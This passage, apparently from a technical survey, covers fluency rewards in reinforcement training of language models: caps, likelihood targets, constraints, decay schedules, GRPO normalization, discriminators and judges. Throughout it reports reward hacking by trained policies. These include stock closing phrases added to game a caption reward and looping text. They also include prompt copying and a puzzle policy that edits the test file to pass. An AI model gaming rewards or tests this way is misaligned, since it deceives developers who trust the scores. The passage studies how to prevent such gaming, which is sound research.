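The recipe also includes a check for over-optimization. A program regularly compares the training reward with a score on held-out videos. If two comparisons in a row show that the reward has clearly risen but the held-out score has not, the weight on precision rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the word limit falls from 60 to 50. This happened at step 150, and the best version of the model came from step 400. The rule does not change the fluency term, so it guards mainly against wordy or inaccurate captions.

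#### What the safeguards missed

Ben Abbes and colleagues also tested the recipe with and without a KL penalty, on about a twelfth of the training data.

| | Before GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions ending in a fact-free closer | 0.4% | 2.7% | 86.2% |
| Captions with a hedge such as "possibly" | 0.9% | 1.7% | 20.4% |
| Precision | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.741 |
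| Recall | 0.487 | 0.502 | 0.453 |

The closing sentence typically began "The scene captures". Each caption used the phrase only once, so neither the repetition count nor the filters could detect it, and it is good English, so the gate would not penalize it. The KL penalty could discourage such endings because the original model seldom wrote them.

On the test videos, the combined score for precision and recall was 2.3 points lower with the penalty than without it. Ben Abbes and colleagues accepted this loss because the score did not fully reflect the empty endings. A developer who chose between the two runs by that score would have picked the one with the stock phrase.

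A predictable closing phrase raises the fluency score of any caption below the cap, so the fluency term may have contributed to the habit of adding one. It may also have helped keep the captions readable. No published run removes only this term, so the experiments do not show its effect.

### Matching the likelihood of human text

YoloMT's cap is one number for all videos. Rita and colleagues instead took a separate target for each prompt from a human-written text, which they call a demonstration:

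reward = −(score of the policy's text − score of the human text)²

In the Wikipedia experiment, the score was the mean log-likelihood and the demonstration was the real continuation of the passage. Human continuations averaged −1.95. If the penalty is the squared difference from this average, it is 0.11 for a text at the original model's −2.28 and 3.10 for a text at the collapsed policy's −0.19.

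Llama 2 trained with this reward reached a mean log-likelihood of −1.94 and no longer looped. Its likelihood also stayed close to the human level in texts much longer than those in training. The judge accepted 33% of its texts as natural, up from 20%, but accepted 73% of the human texts, so matching human likelihood closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Changing the sampling settings of the untrained model worked equally well. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.96 gave a mean of −1.96 and a naturalness score of 0.33, as did dropping the least likely tokens. In this experiment, the target repaired the damage from the plain reward but did no better than these changes, which require no training. According to Rita and colleagues, the target's advantage is that it needs no adjustment for each model, because the demonstrations determine the right level.

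The policy can meet the likelihood target with text that makes little sense. In one sample with a normal likelihood, it continued the article about the stone house in Illinois with details of an arched entry and a bungalow added around 1915, followed by a claim that the house had hosted amateur fencing championships. The sample also lists both the house and its builder as members of the county's historic register.

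In principle, a text could also hit the target by alternating between gibberish and loops. If a quarter of the tokens have log-probabilities of −8 and the rest −0.05, the mean is about −2. The reward for such a text would be no higher than for an ordinary one, so training would not particularly favor it.

The squared distance also favors texts that are all about equally predictable. For a fixed target, the average loss equals the squared error of the policy's mean likelihood plus the variance of its texts' likelihoods. A policy that writes half its texts at −1 and half at −3 has the right average for a target of −2 but still loses 1 point per text. In practice the effect on variety seems to have been slight, because the distribution of likelihoods in the trained policy's texts was close to the human one.

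Rita and colleagues tried the same method on other rewards. In one test, Llama 2 wrote movie reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. Maximizing the score raised it to 2.96, compared with 2.01 for human reviews, but naturalness fell to 0.09. With the human scores as targets, the policy averaged 1.97 and naturalness was 0.68. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 gave slightly higher naturalness, 0.74, but finding that weight took several training runs.

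A target can also stop a policy from increasing a reward that is still useful. In a summarization test, the policy that maximized a preference score reached 5.64 with a naturalness of 0.98 and no visible damage, while the targeted policy stopped at 4.17 with a naturalness of 0.97. This is less of a concern for likelihood, because text more predictable than human writing is rarely better. The exception is a prompt whose best answer is short and formulaic but whose demonstration is elaborate, since the target then penalizes the plain answer.

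### Constraints and adjustable weights

Instead of changing the reward formula, a developer can state the required level of fluency and let the training program find the weight. The condition might be that the policy's average log-likelihood must be at least −2. The program then adjusts the weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, after each batch:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (required level − average log-likelihood))

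With a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.5, a batch that averages −3 raises the weight to 0.6. A batch that averages −1.5 lowers it to 0.45, and ten such batches in a row lower it to zero. The fluency reward then has no influence until the average falls below −2.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this alternation as the standard approach in constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the rewards usually come from models of people's preferences. For any fixed weights, the problem is to maximize a weighted sum of rewards under a KL penalty.

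Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to over-optimization in 2023. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the method for comparison, it has two stages:

1. The developer trains a policy to maximize the reward without a KL penalty and plots a more trusted measure of quality against it. The reward level at which quality stops improving is the proxy point.
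2. The developer trains again, with multipliers that steer the reward to the proxy point and hold it there.

The multipliers can range from −1 to 1. A negative weight penalizes further increases in the reward, so the constraint works like a target. If the weight could not fall below zero, the constraint would work more like a cap. The reimplementation also used clipping to keep the multipliers in this range, replacing a smooth function that reacted slowly and left the weights high for too long after the policy had met the constraints. With a fluency reward, the policy could drift towards loops during such a delay.

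Rita and colleagues point out that their method needs neither the extra training run nor the trusted measure, since demonstrations replace the proxy point. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether a developer has demonstrations or a trusted measure and the compute for an extra run. A proxy point comes from observed quality, so it could lie below or above the human average, while demonstrations supply the human level even if quality peaks elsewhere.

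A constraint on an average is also weaker than a cap on each text. If half the texts are loops at −0.2 and half are gibberish at −3.8, the average is −2 and the policy satisfies the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also argues that the mathematical guarantees for adjustable multipliers hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. The final policy may therefore violate the constraint.

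That paper proposes a fixed penalty for harmful content that applies only when the expected harm exceeds a threshold. The fluency counterpart for a single text would be the penalty max(0, c − m), which is zero when the text is likely enough. This equals c − min(m, c), so subtracting it from the task reward is the same as adding a capped fluency reward, apart from a constant.

### Rewards that level off

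With a hard cap, the reward abruptly stops growing once it reaches the cap. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with smoother alternatives by training Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on rewards from a model of human preferences. Another language model judged how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers before reward training.

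Without any limit, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse, and the policy ended with a win rate of 0.1% on a standard set of instructions. Imposing a lower ceiling on the reward improved the win rate. The best results came from

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r is the original reward and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. An answer as good as the reference earns 0.50, one that is a point better earns 0.73, and the step from five points better to six adds only 0.004. This reward gave a win rate of 70.8%.

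Two of the failures are relevant to designing caps. Fu and colleagues tried clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean, and the win rate was 0%, probably because the mean and the limit both rise as the policy improves its score. The limits in YoloMT and in Rita and colleagues' experiment come from text that the policy did not write, so they stay fixed during training. The other failure was a sigmoid shifted to the right, which grew slowly at first and then leveled off abruptly. Although this reward was bounded, the policy exploited it later in training.

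The sigmoid would need changes before it could restrain a fluency reward. If the reference is a human text with a mean log-likelihood of −2, a text that matches it would earn 0.50 and a repetitive loop at −0.2 would earn 0.86. The formula still rewards text for exceeding the reference. That makes sense for preferences, where an answer can be better than the reference, but not for likelihood. To work as a cap, the curve would have to be nearly flat at and above human likelihood.

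The results may also depend on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues used PPO, which trains a critic model to predict rewards, and very large rewards make that prediction harder. Bounding rewards helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With GRPO, the main reason to bound a fluency reward is therefore to avoid rewarding repetitive loops, rather than to stabilize training.

### Lowering the weight over time

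A decay schedule starts with a normal fluency weight and reduces it as training proceeds. A linear schedule subtracts the same amount at each step, and an exponential schedule multiplies the weight by the same factor:

linear: w = w₀ × max(0, 1 − step / T)

exponential: w = w₀ × 2^(−step / h)

Here w₀ is the initial weight, T is the step at which the linear weight reaches zero, and h is the half-life of the exponential weight, in steps.

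Decay changes which texts training favors. Suppose a fluent answer has a task reward of 0.8 and a mean log-likelihood of −2, while a broken answer that exploits the task reward has 0.9 and −5. The fluent answer leads by 3w − 0.1. With w₀ = 0.1, T = 400 and h = 100, the weights and the lead are:

| Step | Linear weight | Fluent answer's lead | Exponential weight | Fluent answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
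| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.006 | −0.081 |
| 800 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.0004 | −0.099 |

The broken answer earns a higher reward than the fluent one once the fluency weight falls below 0.033, at about step 267 with linear decay and step 158 with exponential decay. After that, every group that contains both answers moves the policy towards the broken one.

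Once the fluency weight w decays to zero, the best policy under a KL penalty is the same one a developer would get by never using a fluency reward. It depends only on the task reward and the KL penalty, so if those permit broken language, the fully decayed fluency reward cannot prevent it.

Decay can still affect the result, because training rarely reaches the best policy. If the fluency reward makes broken answers very rare in the first few hundred steps, the policy may not produce any for a long time afterwards, so the task reward cannot reinforce them. Dual learning for translation used temporary support of this kind, reducing the share of parallel sentences in each batch from half to zero. The protection lasts only until the policy produces a broken answer that scores well, which becomes more likely the longer training runs.

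A schedule also has to lower the weight before the fluency reward damages the policy. In the code-reasoning experiment that rewarded low entropy, accuracy peaked after about 30 training steps and then declined. If a fluency reward collapsed a policy this quickly, its weight would still be nearly full under either schedule above. Lowering the weight afterward might not undo the collapse, because a policy that writes almost the same text every time gives GRPO almost no differences to learn from.

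These are theoretical arguments, and the experiments on caps and targets do not test them. Ben Abbes and colleagues kept the fluency weight at 0.1 throughout. Rita and colleagues mention decay only as a variant of the KL penalty, and their runs used fixed KL weights. Letting the KL penalty decay along with the fluency reward would be even riskier, because only the task reward would then influence the language.

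The Lagrange multiplier is also a weight that changes during training, but it depends on the policy's fluency rather than on the step number. It falls to zero while the text is likely enough and rises again if the text deteriorates, so it can respond to broken language that appears late in training. A capped reward with a constant weight does the same for each text without a schedule, because it gives an incentive to raise likelihood only when the text is below the cap.

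## Combining a fluency reward with other reward terms

Caps, targets and schedules change the fluency reward itself. Developers rarely train on fluency alone, however, and the way they combine it with the task reward also affects which texts training favors. The usual combination is a weighted sum:

total = task reward + w × fluency reward

In a sum, a gain in one term can make up for a loss in the other. Suppose that both rewards run from 0 to 1 and a policy writes three texts:

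| Text | Task | Fluency | Sum, w = 0.1 | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word salad with the right facts | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Good text | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 3.00 | 0.48 |
| Stock phrase | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 0.20 |

With a weight of 0.1, poor fluency lowers the total reward by at most 0.1, so the word salad scores 0.90 and the good text only 0.68. The word salad ranks first at weights below 0.375, the good text between 0.375 and 2, and the stock phrase above 2. Scores differ across prompts, so no single weight is sure to rank every group of texts correctly.

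### Multiplying instead of adding

A gate multiplies the task reward by a fluency factor between 0 and 1, as in the last column. The word salad then scores 0 and the good text scores 0.48. Between the extremes, a gate still allows trade-offs. A text with a task reward of 0.9 and a fluency of 0.5 scores 0.45, and so does a text with a task reward of 0.6 and a fluency of 0.75. But halving the fluency halves the total, however good the content is.

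A gate multiplies the task reward by a fluency term, so it gives no signal when the task reward is zero. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, the policy doesn't learn to prefer a readable wrong answer to gibberish. A weighted sum would still give the readable answer a higher reward. Partly for this reason, YoloMT's recipe includes a small additive fluency term alongside its gate.

A gate is also more sensitive than a sum to errors by the fluency judge. If the judge scores a text 0.5 too low, the reward falls by 0.05 in a sum that gives fluency a weight of 0.1, but by 0.45 with a gate when the task reward is 0.9. A judge that treats a rare name or a dialect as an error could therefore cancel most of the reward for a correct answer. The policy also gains more from text that the judge scores too high. If the gate rises with likelihood and has no cap, an answer that states the facts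 once and then repeats itself could open it fully.

The task reward can also gate the fluency reward. Du and colleagues did this by rewarding their speech model for likelihood only if the answer was correct. Fluent wrong answers then get no reward, which protects correctness, but incoherent correct answers still get the full task reward. A fluency gate is meant to prevent this by withholding the task reward from incoherent answers.

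### How normalization cancels the weight

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the fluency weight entirely. Suppose all the samples in a group have the same task reward T, and sample i has fluency fᵢ:

1. The reward of sample i is T + w × fᵢ, and the group's mean reward is T + w × (mean fluency).
2. Subtracting the mean leaves w × (fᵢ − mean fluency), so T drops out.
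3. The standard deviation of the rewards is w × (standard deviation of fluency).
4. Dividing one by the other gives (fᵢ − mean fluency) / (standard deviation of fluency), so w drops out too.

Four samples with fluency scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. A reader might not notice any difference between these texts, but the update is at full strength.

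The weight matters again when the task rewards differ. Suppose the first two of these samples are correct and get a task reward of 1, while the other two are wrong and get 0. At a weight of 0.1, the advantages of the two correct samples differ by only 0.002, whereas the same difference in fluency produced a gap of 0.89 in the tied group.

Ties become more common as the policy improves. With a binary task reward and groups of eight samples, 0.8% of groups are tied when the policy is 50% accurate, 43% at 90% accuracy, and 92% at 99%, where fluency alone determines most of the updates. A decay schedule sets its lowest fluency weights late in training, when tied groups are likely to be most common, so it reduces fluency's influence by much less than it reduces the weight.

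A weight of zero removes the effect. Very small weights also reduce it, because programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the largest advantage in the example is 1.23 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.13 at a weight of 0.001.

A cap on the fluency reward works at any weight. If the cap is 0.80, all four samples earn the same fluency reward and the tied group contributes nothing to the update. The cap has to be low enough for ordinary good text to reach it, because fluency differences below the cap still affect the update at full strength. A fluency gate doesn't help in tied groups unless the shared task reward T is zero, because a nonzero T cancels from T × fᵢ in the same way.

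#### Normalizing each reward separately

The cancellation is one case of a more general loss of information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of two answers with two pass-or-fail rewards. When one answer fails both tests, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the other passes one test or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this form of GRPO can't distinguish combinations of rewards that have the same weighted sum.

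One remedy is to subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues propose another, which they call GDPO. It normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results with their weights, and then rescales all the advantages in the batch together. For the four tied samples, the methods compare as follows:

| Advantage of the most fluent sample | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
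|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| GDPO, before rescaling the batch | 1.34 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| GRPO with fluency capped at 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GDPO, the fluency reward's weight affects tied groups as long as task rewards differ within some other group in the batch. If every group is tied, rescaling the batch cancels the weight again. GDPO also magnifies small fluency differences in mixed groups. In the example with two correct answers, their advantages would differ by 0.089 before rescaling, compared with 0.002 under GRPO.

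Liu and colleagues tested the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. The model followed the format 76.33% of the time with GRPO, 80.66% with GDPO, and 0% without the division. None of their experiments used a fluency reward, so they don't show which method works best with one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly and that updates for conflicting goals can still interfere with each other.

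### Three rewards for generating questions

Xie and colleagues provide an unusually complete comparison of a fluency reward with other terms. Besides negative perplexity, they used two rewards that depend on the document:

- The relevance reward came from a classifier that had learned to distinguish the human-written question for a document from altered ones. Some of the altered questions belonged to another document, and others had a name replaced.
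- The answerability reward rose with a question-answering model's confidence about where in the document the answer was.

They trained the generator on every combination of the three, while it also continued to learn from human-written questions. The automatic results were:

| Rewards used in training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Change in fluency reward | Change in relevance reward | Change in answerability reward |
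|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.46 | 21.39 | – | – | – |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 19.49 | +1.48 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 20.63 | +1.06 | +0.61 | +0.04 |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 18.73 | +1.30 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Fluency, relevance | 15.30 | 19.95 | +1.30 | +0.60 | +0.03 |
| Relevance, answerability | 14.46 | 20.53 | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Fluency, answerability | 14.99 | 18.02 | +1.71 | +0.40 | +0.51 |
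| All three | 15.41 | 19.61 | +1.57 | +0.61 | +0.49 |

BLEU-4 and METEOR both measure overlap with human-written questions, but BLEU-4 rose in every run while METEOR fell. The generator's questions had been too long, and shortening them helped BLEU in particular. By BLEU-4 and the rewards themselves, combining all three looks like a success. People who rated questions from five of the models disagreed:

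| Rewards used in training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 11.8% |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 10.7% |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 4.4% |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 11.0% |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 10.0% |

The relevance reward alone did better than the full combination of rewards on all four measures. The combination made questions less relevant and less answerable than they were before reward training, so the other rewards did not cancel the harm from the fluency reward.

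The answerability reward was the problem. Its median was low both for questions that people could answer and for those they couldn't. The question-answering model seems to have assigned high confidence to dates, so the generator learned to produce questions about them. When the generator was trained with this reward alone, 45.0% of its questions asked "what year", up from 11.2%.

The fluency reward rose only slightly with human fluency ratings, and the correlation was weak. Training on answerability alone raised the fluency reward by 1.30, though this increase was not statistically significant, and the human fluency rating fell from 3.98 to 3.82. The relevance reward agreed best with human ratings. It also correlated with human ratings of fluency and answerability, probably because a wrong name or scrambled logic makes a question worse in several ways at once.

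It isn't clear whether the fluency reward adds anything to relevance, the best single reward. Adding it raised BLEU-4 from 14.83 to 15.30 but lowered METEOR from 20.63 to 19.95, and no one rated the questions from the run that used both rewards.

### Fluent wording with a different meaning

A fluency reward can keep a model's sentences well formed while their meaning changes. Language drift is a model's gradual departure from ordinary usage during training on a goal that does not depend on its wording. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied it with two translation models. One translated French captions into English, and the other translated that English into German. The French–English model earned more reward when the German model gave higher probability to the correct German caption. Both models started with ordinary English as their common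 language, but this reward did not require them to keep it.

Lee and colleagues then added two further terms to the first model's reward. One was the log-likelihood of the English sentence under a separate language model. The other measured how well the sentence matched the photograph that the caption described, a technique known as visual grounding. BLEU for English shows how much of the original language survived, and BLEU for German shows success at the task:

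| Additional reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Image match | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Fluency, scored by a model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, with image match | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Fluency, scored by a model of MS COCO image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| The same, with image match | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Without an additional reward term, the German improved while the English degenerated into strings such as "table table table". The fluency reward corrected most of this, especially when the scoring model was trained on similar captions. It also improved the German, so the two goals did not conflict here. The image-match reward alone barely improved the English, but adding it to the fluency reward gained one to two points.

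The model trained with the fluency reward sometimes left out details. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, it wrote "a old man in a jacket". When a human translation contained an adjective, the unconstrained model used the same word 32% of the time. This share fell to 21% with the fluency reward and rose to 33% when an image-match reward was added. Dropping an adjective often makes a sentence more predictable, so a likelihood reward can favor the omission.

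The models also changed what words meant. One used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions. The German model was learning at the same time and could adapt, so the change did not harm the translation. "Punk" is also an ordinary English noun that fits most places where "child" does, which limits the loss of likelihood. Such substitutions were less common with the fluency reward than in training without constraints, and Lee and colleagues found none when they used both additional terms.

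Likelihood alone would have been a misleading measure of the drift. Training with only the fluency reward produced slightly more probable English than training with an added image-match reward, but that English was further from the human translations. It also contained many stray quotation marks, which are common in text used to train language models but rare in captions.

These were small, older models, and BLEU is a rough measure of meaning. Still, the scoring model had neither the French sentence nor the photograph, and dual learning for translation has the same limitation. Its fluency term also discourages the two translation models from developing a private code, but these results suggest that it only partly prevents one.

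### Choosing the weights

Some developers set the weights by judgment. Upadhyay and colleagues trained a model to change the style of sentences, using reward weights of 2.0 for style, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency. They call the choice heuristic and report no comparison with other weights, so their good results don't show that these weights work better than others.

The effect of each weight also depends on the range of its reward. Here, the style reward for a token runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the content reward from −1 to 1, and the fluency reward from 0 to 1. After weighting, style and content can each change the total by up to 2 points and fluency by up to 0.5, so the nominal weight ratio of 4:2:1 becomes 4:4:1. The ratio for an individual token is different, because style and content rewards apply to different words.

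In GRPO, a reward's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies within a group of answers to the same prompt. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to turn music into computer programs, warns that a high-variance reward can dominate the sum even if the other terms have substantial weights. A developer can check for this by multiplying each reward's weight by its typical standard deviation within a group. Suppose the task reward has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fluency reward has a weight of 0.1. If the fluency reward's standard deviation is 0.01, its contribution is 500 times smaller than the task reward's. If the fluency reward is negative perplexity, with a standard deviation of 50, its contribution is ten times larger.

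Many teams choose the weights by experiment. Xie and colleagues tuned theirs on held-out data and chose 0.2 for fluency and 1 each for relevance and answerability, but human ratings still declined. Lee and colleagues used a grid search. They also tried giving the fluency reward for each word instead of each sentence, but this worked worse. Training possibly favored the frequent fluency signal over the task reward, which came only at the end.

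Even careful tuning of the reward weights may have little effect if one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was easier than getting them right. The share of overlong answers hardly changed when they lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. It rose clearly only at 0.25, and even then not in every test.

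Changes to the length reward's weight had more predictable effects once the reward was given only for correct answers. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Likelihood may be similarly easy to optimize, since a policy can raise it with stock phrases without solving the task. If so, making the fluency reward conditional on correctness could work better than reducing its weight.

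The measure used to compare reward weights matters as much as the search method. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026), which describes a model that plays patients with substance use disorders, tunes the weights using the harmonic mean of two rewards, one for length and one for attention to the prompt. The harmonic mean favors weights that satisfy both goals because a low score on either reward reduces it sharply. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

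But a search that relies on the rewards cannot detect that the policy is exploiting them. In the same experiments, models trained on attention rewards alone scored very highly by copying the prompt word for word. A fluency reward might also miss this copying if the scoring model is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward agrees with human judgments before training on it. A reward that fails this check needs replacing, because changing its weight won't make it measure the right quality.

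### Removing the fluency term alone

Removing a fluency term and leaving everything else unchanged directly tests what the term contributes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a likelihood reward in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, although they aimed to reduce forgetting, not to improve fluency. A language model trained on worked mathematics solutions often gets worse at other subjects, particularly if it would rarely write solutions that way itself. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to rewrite the solutions before the model learned from them.

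A rewrite earned nothing unless its final answer and reasoning passed a check. A passing rewrite earned 1 point plus weighted rewards for likelihood and for diversity, meaning how much it differed from the other correct rewrites. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the mathematics question, computed the likelihoods. The program normalized the mean log-likelihoods within each group and mapped them to values between 0 and 1. The likelihood reward has no threshold above which text counts as likely enough, so it always favors the likelier of two correct rewrites.

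They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on the rewritten solutions:

| Rewards for the rewriting policy | Mathematics score | General score | Rewrites that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, likelihood and diversity | 21.12 | 43.17 | 74.96% |
| Without likelihood | 20.73 | 39.37 | 74.58% |
| Without diversity | 20.18 | 40.93 | 75.34% |
| Correctness only | 20.07 | 39.23 | 78.25% |

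The general score was 45.21 before this training, so the likelihood reward prevented well over half of the drop. It helped more when combined with the diversity reward. Adding likelihood to correctness alone raised the general score by 1.70 points, while adding likelihood to correctness and diversity raised the score by 3.80. Adding diversity without likelihood raised it by only 0.14. Likelihood may have helped more alongside diversity because the diversity reward kept the policy from settling on one highly probable template.

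Giving the likelihood and diversity rewards to incorrect rewrites as well lowered the mathematics score from 21.12 to 19.52 and the share of rewrites that passed from 74.96% to 71.58%. The weighted-sum example predicts this, since a likely but wrong rewrite could then make up for part of its lost correctness reward.

The experiment did not test fluency, because no one rated how the rewrites read. Likelihood was also close to the real goal, which was to produce text that the original model could easily learn from. Du and colleagues' speech model provides more direct evidence, but its fluency grade rose by only 0.09 on a two-point scale.

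Other recent ablations remove something similar to a fluency reward. In *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026), a conversation partner for schoolchildren learning English had to keep to a limited vocabulary. Training with GRPO on the vocabulary rules alone reduced violations to 2.57% but made the replies repetitive and dull. Adding a learned quality score and diversity rewards gave the best quality but raised violations to 6.79%. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) switched off fluency controls during generation, not training, while other settings pushed the model away from clichés. Originality was high, but perplexity exceeded 88,000. Both systems needed some control on the language, but neither experiment shows that it has to be a likelihood reward.

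## Other ways to keep generated text fluent

Caps, gates and weighting limit the harm a likelihood reward can do, but the reward still measures how predictable a text is. Developers can measure something closer to fluency by training a classifier to tell human text from generated text, having a language model grade the writing, or counting repeated phrases. Some teams use no fluency reward and rely on the fluency the policy had before training.

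### Discriminators

A discriminator is a classifier that learns, while the policy trains, to tell human-written texts from the policy's texts. The policy earns more for texts that the discriminator classifies as human. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used the reward

reward = C × D

where C is 1 if the answer passes the task's check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the text. The program keeps updating the discriminator on recent samples from the policy and on human answers to the same prompts.

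A perfect discriminator would give a text with certain features the score

D = h / (h + q)

where h is the share of human texts with those features and q is the share of the policy's texts with them. In one experiment, a policy trained only on the task reward gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A perfect discriminator that saw only the tone would give these scores:

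| Share of the policy's stories that are ominous | D for an ominous story | D for any other story |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The reward for a writing pattern falls as the policy overuses it, and the reward for a tone rises when the policy underuses it. A likelihood reward can't correct overuse this way, because a frozen scoring model gives a text the same score however often the policy writes it.

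The formula multiplies C by D because a more obvious choice, log(D / (1 − D)), can penalize correct answers. With a perfect discriminator, the average of this log-ratio over the policy's texts is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never above zero. Correct answers would then earn less on average than wrong ones, which earn exactly 0.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model had to fix bugs in Python programs. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the task reward alone. The policy trained with the discriminator made small repairs like those of human programmers, while the policy trained without it rewrote whole programs despite an instruction not to.

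In story writing, the task reward was given when a language model judged the policy's story better than a human one. The policy's win rate, as measured by a different, stronger judge, rose from 2% to 22%. Training with the task reward alone did slightly better on this measure, but about 30% of the resulting stories were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods.

The last task was a set of arithmetic puzzles that a model could also pass by editing the file that tested its answer. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated in about 1% of cases. Cheating briefly became common around step 30, then died out, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. With the task reward and a KL penalty, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty weight Damani and colleagues tried. They suggest that the KL penalty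 failed because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can share many tokens and local patterns with a legitimate one.

These results are good evidence about style and variety but weaker evidence about fluency. In the story task, the discriminator received only short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone, written by another language model. Such a description could easily omit a clumsy sentence or a repeated paragraph. When the discriminator received the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories then varied widely during training, and the task reward ended up lower.

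Keeping the two models in balance is also difficult. D is close to 0 for all generated texts if the discriminator recognizes every one, and close to 0.5 if it can't distinguish the two kinds of text. Either way, the answers in a group get almost the same reward, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the remaining noise. Damani and colleagues skipped that division, updated the discriminator only while its accuracy was below 80%, and mixed older samples into its training data. They still list instability among the method's limitations.

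*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a learned reward that could no longer distinguish human from generated text. The reward had learned to score expert writing, such as published papers and prize-winning fiction, above the output of current models. Training raised the policy's score on a rubric from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 10.0 for human texts, but distorted features such as sentence length, paragraphing and semicolon use. Adding rewards computed by simple code moved these features back towards human values and left the rubric score at 8.2. Such code takes little compute and is hard to exploit on the feature it measures, but a developer must first notice which features have drifted.

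### Language models as judges

A language model can grade fluency directly if the prompt specifies what to look for, as the judge in YoloMT's gate did. In principle, a judge can recognize that a rare name is correct or that an unusual image is deliberate, whereas a likelihood reward penalizes both. The policy can still exploit whatever the judge overlooks, as YoloMT's empty closing sentences showed.

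Many developers use a broader rubric, a list of criteria for good writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In their baseline, a judge scored each story against all 13 criteria at once. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that another model preferred to the untrained model's did not consistently improve.

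The language also got worse. A score for repeated word sequences, where lower is better, rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58 after. In some stories the policy inserted foreign tokens in the middle of English sentences. None of the 13 criteria covered grammar or repetition. The closest one was about narrative voice and style, so the judge had little basis for marking a story down for either fault.

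Their alternative changes both the scoring and the schedule:

1. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in a group two at a time on a single criterion.
2. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins.
3. Every 100 steps, the program adds another criterion, which receives half of the total weight. The earlier criteria share the other half.

The 100-step interval came from runs that each trained on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Switching criteria at that point interrupts over-optimization of the old one.

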